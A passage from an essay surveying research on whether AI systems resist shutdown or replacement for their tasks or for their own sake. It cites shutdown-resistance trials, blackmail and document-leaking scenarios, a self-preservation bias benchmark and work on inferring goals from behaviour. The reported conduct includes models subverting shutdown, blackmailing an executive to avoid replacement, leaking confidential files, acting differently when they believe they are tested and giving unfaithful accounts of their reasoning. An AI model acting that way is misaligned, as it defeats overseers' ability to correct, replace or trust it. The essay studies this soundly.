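A planner therefore protects itself only from dangers it knows about, and only while it still has work to do. Suppose a planning robot has to fetch a ball from a pond and doesn't know that water will ruin its circuits. It will wade in, whereas a robot with a built-in aversion to water would stay out. If the planner does know that water will ruin its circuits, it will find another way to reach the ball. But once it has delivered the ball and has nothing else to do, it has no reason to stay out of the pond.

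Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this reasoning a mathematical form in 2021. As Altman (2026) summarises it in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, they proved that optimal policies tend to seek power under mild conditions. The simplest case is a counting argument in which shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent reach any of nine others. If we have no idea which of the ten the agent's goal favours, the chance that it favours shutdown is one in ten. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later applied the idea to trained agents. They assumed that training settles what an agent values only in the situations it has met, and that every set of values consistent with the training is equally likely. Thorstad (2026) finds this assumption implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that has learned not to steal garden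 snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never met one, because it has learned something about theft. Similarly, an agent might learn from other cases that it should honour requests to shut down.

Thorstad also criticises the informal version of the argument. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A request to shut down can also be evidence that people have noticed some danger in letting the system continue, so even a planner that cares only about results might decide to stop.

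Designers can also try to remove an agent's reason to keep running. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. As Thorstad explains, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long one would bring far more coins. He objects that this worsens performance. Still, these agents collect coins competently without trying to prolong their runs, so doing a task well doesn't always require an interest in continuing.

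### The test of an equally good successor

To tell a planner from an agent that wants to continue for its own sake, we need a situation in which they would act differently. Suppose a task is worth 10 and the agent would finish it with probability 0.9. Someone wants to replace the agent with a successor that would finish the task with probability q. The agent can prevent this, but doing so costs 1. If it cares only about the task, it compares

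resisting: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

giving way: 10q.

The first agent resists only if q is below 0.8. A second agent that cares about the task in the same way but also values its own continuation at 3 would always resist, because resisting is worth 11 to it and even a perfect successor is worth only 10.

| Successor's chance of finishing | Resisting, for an agent that cares only about the task | Resisting, for an agent that also values continuing | Giving way, for either |
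|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no successor) | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.9 (equally good) | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 (perfect) | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Both agents resist when there is no successor or a poor one, so an observer can't tell them apart. When the successor is equally good, only the agent that values continuing resists. But the test misses weak preferences. An agent that valued its continuation at 0.5 would also give way, because it would lose more than that by resisting. A better successor makes the test even less sensitive, since an agent would have to value continuing at more than 2 to resist replacement by a perfect one.

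A similar test is to try to switch each agent off after it has finished. The first agent would lose 1 by resisting and gain nothing, so it allows the shutdown. The second would also lose 1 but would gain 3, so it resists.

The results are harder to interpret if the agent doubts what it is told. Suppose someone promises a perfect successor, but the agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the promise is false and the successor would never finish the task. Giving way is then worth only 7.5, so even the agent that cares only about the task resists.

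An agent may obey a shutdown instruction even though it wants to continue. If the agent that values continuing also puts a value of 5 on obeying an instruction to allow shutdown, giving way to an equally good successor is worth 14 to it and resisting is worth 11, so it complies. Compliance therefore shows only that any wish to continue was weaker than the reasons against resisting.

Even a clear case of resistance would not show why the agent resisted. It might value its existence, have a fear-like aversion to shutdown, or be copying the way robots behave in films.

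### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) is the largest shutdown study, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. All three researchers work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour. In the basic set-up, as Thorstad describes it, a model had to solve a list of maths problems, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

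These rates depended heavily on the instructions. Thorstad reports that when the user's message also told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when Grok 4 was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which sets out a model's general instructions, than in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

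This is like the case in the example with no successor. The task is unfinished and nobody else will finish it, so an agent that cares only about the task has as clear a reason to resist as one that wants to live. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade describe the models as subverting shutdown to complete the task. They think something like a drive to finish tasks explains much of what they saw, and they do not claim to have found a wish to survive.

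A model that resists shutdown to finish its tasks may be following a plan or a habit. It might work out that it can't solve any more problems once it is off. Or training might have given it a habit of getting past whatever stands between it and a finished task, whether that is a missing file or a shutdown. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suspect something of this kind, because training on maths and coding mainly rewards the correct final answer. One way to find out would be to tell the model that the remaining problems no longer count. A model following a plan would then have no reason to resist, while one acting from habit might still resist.

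Chin also reports that Palisade's models resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again. A fear of death could explain this, but a purely instrumental agent would also have more reason to resist permanent shutdown, because after a temporary one it might still finish its task.

Google DeepMind researchers who study how models arrive at their behaviour ran a similar experiment with three models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. It did not return when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced. In another version, the request to shut down came only after the model had handed in its answers, and the models complied every time.

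The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Their last condition is the most informative because the task was finished, so the models no longer had an instrumental reason to stay on. An agent that strongly valued its own continuation should still have resisted, unless it cared even more about following the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that these models had no preference for continuing strong enough to override a clear request in this setting, though it does not rule out a weak one.

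Some critics of the DeepMind analysis replied that they had expected its findings, based on the theory of instrumental goals. A model that complies with a clear instruction may only be giving more weight to instructions than to the task, and it will still have a reason to avoid shutdown in situations the instruction doesn't cover. The critics therefore thought that clarifying the prompt fixed only one case.

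The DeepMind researchers did not deny that the models had an instrumental reason to resist. But they distinguished between a reason that arises from the current task and a general tendency towards self-preservation that a model would carry across tasks. They considered the task-specific reason much less worrying, because developers could tell the model each time that human control comes first. The critics answered that a model without a lasting tendency can still be dangerous, since it could work out in each task that it does better by staying on.

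The two sides largely agree about what the models were doing. They disagree about whether written instructions will be enough to set the goals of more capable models and the limits on those goals. More trials with maths problems are unlikely to settle that. Thorstad adds that Palisade's study tested a single task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4.

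### Replacement by a system with the same goals

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to the test of an equally good successor. In the experiment, sixteen models from several companies each played an email assistant at a fictional firm. The assistant learned from the firm's emails that another AI system would replace it later that day, and that the executive behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop the replacement.

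In one version, the model had instructions to promote American interests, and its successor would work for opposing goals. In another, it had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, the successor had the same priorities and performed better. Twelve of the sixteen models still blackmailed the executive at least once in a hundred runs of the second version, and six did so in more than half of the runs.

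| Model | Blackmail rate, successor with opposing goals | Blackmail rate, successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaves much like the agent in the example that cares only about its task. It resists a successor that would undo its work and accepts one that would continue it. Claude Opus 4 behaves much the same with either successor, as we would expect from an agent that values its own continuation. However, the comparison is confounded because the researchers gave the successor the same goals and removed the model's assigned goal at the same time.

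The models' written reasoning suggests more than one motive. Some hardly considered the successor and argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others distrusted the claim that the successor had the same priorities, or distrusted an executive who was having an affair. In the example, a 25 percent chance that the promise was false was enough to make a purely instrumental agent resist. A few models immediately made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical", and some invented ethical rules that allowed it. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. Its researchers also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

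The scenario may have encouraged the behaviour. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 were more likely to misbehave, which partly explains those two models' high rates of misbehaviour. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on an informal test in which the self-preservation result seemed to depend on one line of the system prompt, apparently about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If so, the models had a strong hint that continuing to operate mattered, even in the version without an assigned goal.

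Blackmail is also poor evidence of a survival motive in particular. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, the fictional company guaranteed that it would not shut the model down or restrict it, but changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. All sixteen models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict from the blackmail scenario, no model blackmailed anyone. Either a threat or a goal conflict was therefore enough to produce serious misbehaviour, so a model's willingness to do harm doesn't tell us whether survival or its goal matters more to it.

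It is also hard to know whether the models took the situation seriously. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was being tested and 55.1 percent of those where it said the situation was real. Anthropic points out that its tests might therefore underestimate how often models would do this in real use, though it had seen no real cases at the time.

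*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of several worrying tendencies in models available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it, with serious limitations, not that it is improbable. The evidence came only from narrow experiments, and none of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

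Imitation could produce the same behaviour without any calculation. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic traces the behaviour to the model's training data, particularly internet text and fiction in which AI systems are deceptive and preoccupied with self-preservation. A model trained on such stories might resist replacement because that is what an AI in its position usually does in them.

Chin describes a May 2026 follow-up in which Anthropic trained Claude on many examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. This fits the idea that stories contributed to the problem. But such training also teaches a model what it ought to do, so it may have strengthened a competing motive without removing the original one. Chin notes that other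 kinds of misbehaviour, including secret tampering with code, still appeared in Anthropic's later tests.

### One decision in two roles

In a more recent test, models only had to make a recommendation. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the benchmark scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should replace the old one with the new one. The new system always had the higher average score, by up to five percentage points. Each model faced the same decision twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one.

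The researchers' self-preservation rate measures how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and installing the new one when it was the new one. A model might reasonably recommend against switching because one extra point isn't worth the trouble, but it should then do so in both roles. Ordinary caution therefore doesn't raise the rate if a model applies it consistently.

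Across 1,000 scenarios, the rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before it answers. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent. General ability made little difference, and closely related models could differ widely, with GPT-5.1 at 20.3 percent and GPT-5.2 at 61.3 percent. Models playing the old system often brought up switching costs and operational risks that weren't in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the new one.

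Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the two systems as an outsider. The models' answers as the new system generally agreed with the outsider's view, while in the models with the highest rates, the answers as the old system often did not. They conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from models resisting replacement when they answer as the old system. But the pattern depends on the size of the improvement. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the one model whose results they show in detail, the outsider mostly sided with the old system when the improvement was small, and the answers as the new system departed from that view. Self-promotion therefore seems to account for part of the rate, at least in that model.

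Both effects could also come from role-play. A debater who is given one side of a motion in the morning and the other in the afternoon will argue for both, which isn't evidence of a survival instinct. Similarly, a model that treats its role as a side to argue for would have a high self-preservation rate without caring what happens to either system. Migliarini and colleagues say that the rate measures the preferences revealed by the model's choices, not its motives.

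More reasoning usually lowered the rate. For the small model Qwen3-8B, it was 85.6 percent with reasoning switched off and 41.6 percent with reasoning on. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at the highest. We would not expect this if the models had a settled wish to continue, because thinking longer about a better successor would give them no reason to step aside. The result fits a quick, trained response that the model partly corrects on reflection. The researchers also raise a less reassuring explanation, which is that models that reason at length may recognise the test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

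The rate also depended on how the researchers described the successor. When they called it a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model after further training, one Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent. Calling it a competitor raised the rate to 81.4 percent. Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as resistance to a break in identity. But a purely instrumental agent might also prefer a fine-tuned version of itself, because that version is more likely to share the agent's goals and fit in with existing systems. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1 percent, and to 3.2 percent for the version of the model that reasons first.

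In a further experiment, the models answered under their own names and compared themselves with real competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent, although Migliarini and colleagues judged Claude's scores to be stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This looks more like loyalty to a product family than a wish to survive, since Gemini 3 Pro would replace it just as completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores than its own, so its low self-preservation rate may reflect excessive deference rather than a fair weighing of the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 risked failing their own tasks to gain information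 for the group, although some of these already believed they were disqualified.

### Looking for the motive in an agent's traces

Altman tried to separate the two kinds of self-preservation directly. He built simple agents on a ten-by-ten grid with a goal and a shutdown trap. One kind of agent is built only to stay on for as long as possible. The other is built to collect reward and stays on because that helps. Because he wrote the agents' objectives himself, he could check whether a detector told the two kinds apart.

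The detector is a small neural network that takes in a record of each agent's position, actions and rewards, and whether the agent is still running. Altman measured how strongly one half of the network's internal units depended on the other half, using a formula from quantum mechanics that can be calculated on an ordinary computer. He expected this dependence to be stronger for agents that value continuing to run for its own sake, because continuing would then be connected to everything else they do.

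In the main experiment, with 30 records of each kind, the detector classified all the agents correctly. When Altman gradually increased the weight that an agent placed on its own continuation, the measure tended to rise. This is useful because an agent might well care about both its task and its survival, as the second agent in the replacement example does.

The detector did much worse on agents designed to fool it. It wrongly flagged 40 percent of "high-entropy" control agents, which behave very irregularly, as valuing their own continuation. Among agents that mimicked this kind of self-preservation, the error rate was between 40 and 75 percent. The difference between the two main kinds of agent almost vanished on a fifty-by-fifty grid, and in a one-dimensional corridor the measure was slightly higher for the wrong kind. Altman regards the detector as a first step and says it is not ready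 for use on deployed systems.

He presents the method as a way to look beneath behaviour, but the network's only input is a record of what an agent did and what happened to it. The network can find patterns there that a human observer would miss. But if an agent that wants to keep operating and an agent that wants to finish its task left identical records, the detector would give both the same score.

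## Why behaviour leaves goals and machinery undetermined

Altman's detector had to work backwards from what an agent did to what it was after. Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses the usual process of going from a reward to a policy. Someone observes the policy and looks for a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They hoped machines could use these methods to learn skills from experts, and scientists could use them to find out what an animal or other natural system is maximising. If the methods worked from behaviour alone, watching an AI for long enough would show whether it values its own survival.

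A reward fits an agent's behaviour if, in every situation, no other action would have brought more reward in the long run. This condition is so weak that a reward of zero for everything always meets it, because every action then does equally well. Doubling a reward that fits, or adding two that fit, gives another that fits. Suppose a delivery robot goes under the nearest roof whenever it rains. It might get reward for staying dry, for being under a roof in bad weather, or for any mixture of the two. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose a reward, but it is not evidence that the agent has that reward.

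### Rewards that cancel out

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, which is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, its reward goes up by

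γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A designer can give each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step the agent has to wait. This addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks.

Suppose γ is 1, so that later rewards count as much as immediate ones, and that a library has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. A robot then gains 5 for entering the library and loses 5 for leaving. Each visit adds nothing in total, so the robot goes in only if it has some other reason to. If the designer rewards entering but forgets to subtract 5 for leaving, the robot can collect unlimited reward by walking in and out.

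Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 result, quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and every move in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them forever. If each move back also carries a penalty of 3, the pair totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

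The general proof rests on the same cancellation. Along any route, each potential is added once, when the agent arrives, and subtracted once, when it moves on. With γ = 1, only the potentials of the first and last situations are left. If the last one is zero, the added reward lowers every route's total by the same amount, Φ(start), so the ranking of routes doesn't change. The last potential has to be zero because a robot that ended its run inside the library would otherwise keep the 5, and might go there to finish. The argument also holds with discounting. With γ = 0.9, entering the library adds 4.5, each further step inside subtracts 0.5 and leaving subtracts 5, and these amounts again sum to zero once the later ones are discounted.

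Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we know more about the environment, any other addition to the reward can make the agent's best policy worse at the original task, except one that only rescales the whole reward. In the lever example, the novelty bonus was never subtracted later, so it could change the agent's last pull.

Two agents can have quite different rewards and the same best policy. One robot might get something like pleasure on entering a library and something like regret on leaving, while another is indifferent to libraries. After perfect training, an observer could not tell from their behaviour which robot had which motive.

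Designers add such rewards to speed up learning, but Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner without the extra reward can follow exactly the same course during training. Many learners keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Suppose the second robot gets no reward for libraries but starts with estimates that are 5 higher for every action it can take inside one. Its estimates for those actions then stay exactly 5 above the first robot's throughout training. Because the difference is the same for every action available at a given place, it doesn't affect which action looks best there. For a broad class of learners, then, no one could tell, even from a complete record of behaviour during training, which robot had the extra reward and which started with higher estimates.

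### Wanting, competence and habit

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's foresight, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy.

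The robot that shelters from rain could have any of three designs and behave identically. It might be rewarded for being dry and have a planner that finds the best action. It might be penalised for being dry and have a planner that reliably finds the worst action. Or it might have no reward at all, only a fixed rule to go under a roof when it rains.

Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because we can always suppose that the planner ignores the reward and simply produces the observed policy. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, and still can't infer the reward from it.

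When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A few extra lines of code can run the shortest explanation that fits, record the resulting policy and turn that record into a fixed rule, so the fixed-rule explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest one. A few different lines can put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, so an agent that wants R and an agent that wants the opposite and always fails also have descriptions of about the same length.

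This depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation of human behaviour most people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones. For example, people's bids for goods can depend on the last digits of their social security number if an experimenter mentions them first, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable account of a person would have to include the correct strength of this bias for each kind of purchase, and of hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants differed over which choice was rational, and some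 changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The minus signs need not mean that the robots want different things. An engineer can write a route-finder that maximises a score or one that minimises a cost, and nobody thinks the two programs want opposite things. We could treat the robots the same way by saying that an agent wants whatever its planning reliably brings about, but this doesn't cover the fixed rule, which involves no planning, and it gives the wrong answer for agents that make mistakes. A man who goes on smoking may want to smoke, or he may keep failing to stop even though he wants to, and someone who hopes to help him needs to know which.

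People make such judgements about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these "normative assumptions" from observation. The assumptions seem to work well enough between humans, who have similar bodies and brains. Someone who concludes that a model is afraid because it resists shutdown is relying on them too, but has much less reason to expect them to hold.

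### What more data can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues kept the assumption that we know how an agent turns its reward into behaviour, and worked out what unlimited data of various kinds would then reveal about the reward.

Perfect behaviour reveals surprisingly little, because an agent that always takes the best action doesn't show how much better it is than the next best. Mistakes are more informative if costly ones are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual model, someone who compares two courses of action prefers B to A with probability

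e^(βG(B)) ÷ (e^(βG(A)) + e^(βG(B))),

where G is the total reward of a course and β measures how reliable the choices are. With β = 1, the better course wins 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, and 95 percent of the time if it is better by 3. An observer with enough data can therefore calculate the size of the difference from the frequency of mistakes. Someone who never made a mistake would choose the better course every time in both cases.

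How much we can learn about a reward from choices also depends on what is being compared. Comparisons of complete runs that start from the same place can't detect the robot's reward for visiting the library, because the 5 gained on entering and the 5 lost on leaving cancel. A short fragment that ends inside the library includes the gain but not the loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward completely, except for events that can never happen. The result requires exact probabilities for every comparison, which no real experiment could supply.

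Agents with different goals can also behave the same way in one environment but differently in another. Suppose three robots choose to go through a door that is equally likely to lead to a garden or a garage. The first gets 4 points in either place. The second gets 8 in the garden and nothing in the garage. The third gets 100 in the garden and loses 92 in the garage. Each gets 4 on average, so the robots treat the door alike as long as the odds stay the same. If someone then blocks the way to the garden, the first robot still gains 4 by going through, the second gains nothing, and the third loses 92, so it would do a great deal to avoid the door.

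Skalse and colleagues generalised this. If the odds of an action's outcomes change between two environments, rewards that fit the agent's behaviour in the first can give that action any value in the second. A reward inferred in the first environment therefore doesn't guarantee what the agent will do in situations where those odds have changed. The result applies only if rewards depend on where an action leads, not only on the situation and the action.

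Combining data with different gaps can narrow down the possibilities. Most kinds of data from a single environment seem to leave similar gaps, so Skalse and colleagues suggest observing the agent in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolved the ambiguity for agents that get extra reward for keeping their choices random in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Observing such agents across several tasks can also help.

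The ambiguity is harmless in some applications. Someone who wants to reproduce an agent's best behaviour in the same environment can usually use any of the rewards that fit, since they all lead to that behaviour. But developers train and test AI systems in one set of conditions and release them into another, where rewards that previously led to the same behaviour may lead to different behaviour.

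### Similar rhythms, sums and mistakes

Even if we knew an agent's goal exactly, we would still not know how it pursues that goal. A well-studied example from biology is a small circuit of nerve cells that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three groups of cells fire one after another, about once a second, in an order that hardly varies. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of their connections. They compared the resulting rhythms with recordings from real lobsters. More than 400,000 versions, or about 2 percent, matched the animals on every measure. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms even though a connection that was strong in one was weak in another.

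The other 98 percent of versions did not match, so the rhythm rules out most combinations of settings. The study is good evidence that nobody can work out a circuit's settings from its output alone. But all the versions had the same kinds of cells in the same basic layout, so the study did not compare designs as different as a planner and a fear circuit.

Neural networks can also learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 8 + 9 = 5, but with 59 positions instead of 12. The networks arranged the numbers in a circle and found the sum in one of two ways.

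The Clock method adds angles. It starts at 8, turns through nine more hours and arrives at 5. The Pizza method draws a straight line between the two numbers and takes its midpoint. For 8 and 9, the midpoint lies in the direction of 8.5. Doubling that gives 17, which is 5 on the dial. If the dial has a radius of 1, the midpoint between a and b lies at a distance of

|cos(π(a − b) ÷ 12)|

from the centre. For 8 and 9, this is 0.97, close to the edge. For 2 and 8, which are opposite each other, it is 0. The midpoint is then the centre itself, which doesn't lie in any direction, so the method fails. Pizza networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on the next.

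Clock and Pizza networks both learned to add correctly, so their answers did not show which method they used. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by how strongly each network favoured the right answer, which depended on how far apart the two numbers were in Pizza networks but hardly at all in Clock networks. Modest changes to a network's design, such as its width, could determine which method it learned. Some networks seemed to use several imperfect methods in parallel.

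Large language models can be just as unlike us. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum, while a parallel route determines from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

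The mismatch is not very surprising, because the model could learn from text how people explain addition but had to develop its own way of doing sums during training. A model's explanation of why it explored something or resisted shutdown may likewise be the one a person would give. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers can also be unreliable, and Richardson and colleagues note that it can be less reliable in larger models than in smaller ones.

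Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared successes, but they can also mislead. People counting basketball passes often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit, and in another study most radiologists missed a gorilla that researchers had added to a chest scan. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Shin gave four models written descriptions of 64 scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening problem. When asked for all significant findings, the models nearly always reported the second problem. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second problem only 8 percent of the time.

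Shin argues that the mechanism probably differs, because these models don't have the same limit on attention as humans. He attributes the omission to how a narrow instruction affects what a model reports. If he is right, a model may be able to use information that it leaves out, whereas people who miss the gorilla are astonished when they see the video again. But he studied only what the models wrote, so although his results show a similar omission, his explanation of the difference is still a hypothesis.

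### How different is different?

Multiple realizability is the idea that one mental state or ability can have many different physical bases. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made it famous in the 1960s. He observed that an octopus can presumably be hungry, although its brain is very unlike ours. Many philosophers took this to show that no kind of mental state could be identical with a kind of brain state.

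William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that the argument relies on comparing minds loosely and brains strictly. Human and octopus hunger are counted as the same only because both lead to eating, while the two brains are counted as different because of their details. If we describe both hunger and brains in detail, an octopus's hunger may no longer be the same state as ours, and if we describe both loosely, the brains may turn out to have a good deal in common. Bechtel and Mundale also note that neuroscientists map brain areas partly by what they do, and learn about human brains by studying those of other species. That would hardly work if each species produced the same abilities in an unrelated way.

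In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that two systems are a real case of multiple realization only if they do the same thing in different ways. Shapiro had earlier illustrated this with corkscrews. A corkscrew with levers and one that you simply pull meet the condition because they remove corks differently. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. Polger and Shapiro think that real cases are much rarer than philosophers have supposed.

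By this standard, the lobster circuits are a doubtful case, since they could be one mechanism with different settings. The Clock and the Pizza are also in question, because McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm for modular addition. Claude's way of adding is a better example, because it includes a separate estimate of the sum's approximate size, and the schoolbook method has no such step.

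The critics also have a point about curiosity. In the lever example, a calculator and an agent with a novelty bonus could choose differently on the last pull, so their behaviour differs when described in enough detail. This is good reason to expect that careful testing will often reveal whether a system has a drive or is calculating. But it doesn't help someone who has seen only the longer games. The inference that Soares rejects starts from a loose description ("it investigates things") and ends with a specific one ("it is curious as we are"). Bechtel and Mundale find much the same fault in Putnam.

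The right level of detail for comparing systems depends on the purpose. Da Pelo and colleagues quote a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. Richardson and colleagues think that requiring the same algorithm and basic operations asks too much of an AI. They propose comparing systems by broader features of how they work, such as whether they make many attempts and revise them after failures. By that measure, a mathematician has something in common with a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. Someone who wants to know whether an AI will give up an investigation when it stops being useful needs a finer comparison, but not one that goes down to individual neurons.

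A different objection comes from research on neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even with different designs and training data. Its main test compares two networks by taking an item, such as a photograph, listing the other items that each network represents most similarly, and counting how many appear on both lists. Networks that were better at vision tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models, working from captions, also agreed more with vision models that saw the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggested that all these networks are approaching the same model of the world because they are all modelling the same world. If the same held for motives, there might be fewer kinds of mind than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

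The evidence for convergence is mixed. Agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot or a little. In 2025, Jha and colleagues supported the idea by translating one text model's representations into another's without any matching examples to learn from. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

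Similar representations can also arise without a similar process. Centaur's developers reported that its internal representations became more like human brain activity after training on human choices. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without this training could also match brain scans closely. They argue that a network and a person may represent a task similarly just because they received the same descriptions and had to give the same kinds of answer.

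Two agents could agree completely about the world and still have different motives. Two chess players can see the same threats on the board while each tries to beat the other. A language model needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next, whether or not anything in the model works like fear. If Huh and colleagues are right, we should expect AI systems to share many of our concepts, but showing that they also share our drives would take a separate argument.

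### What breaks a tie

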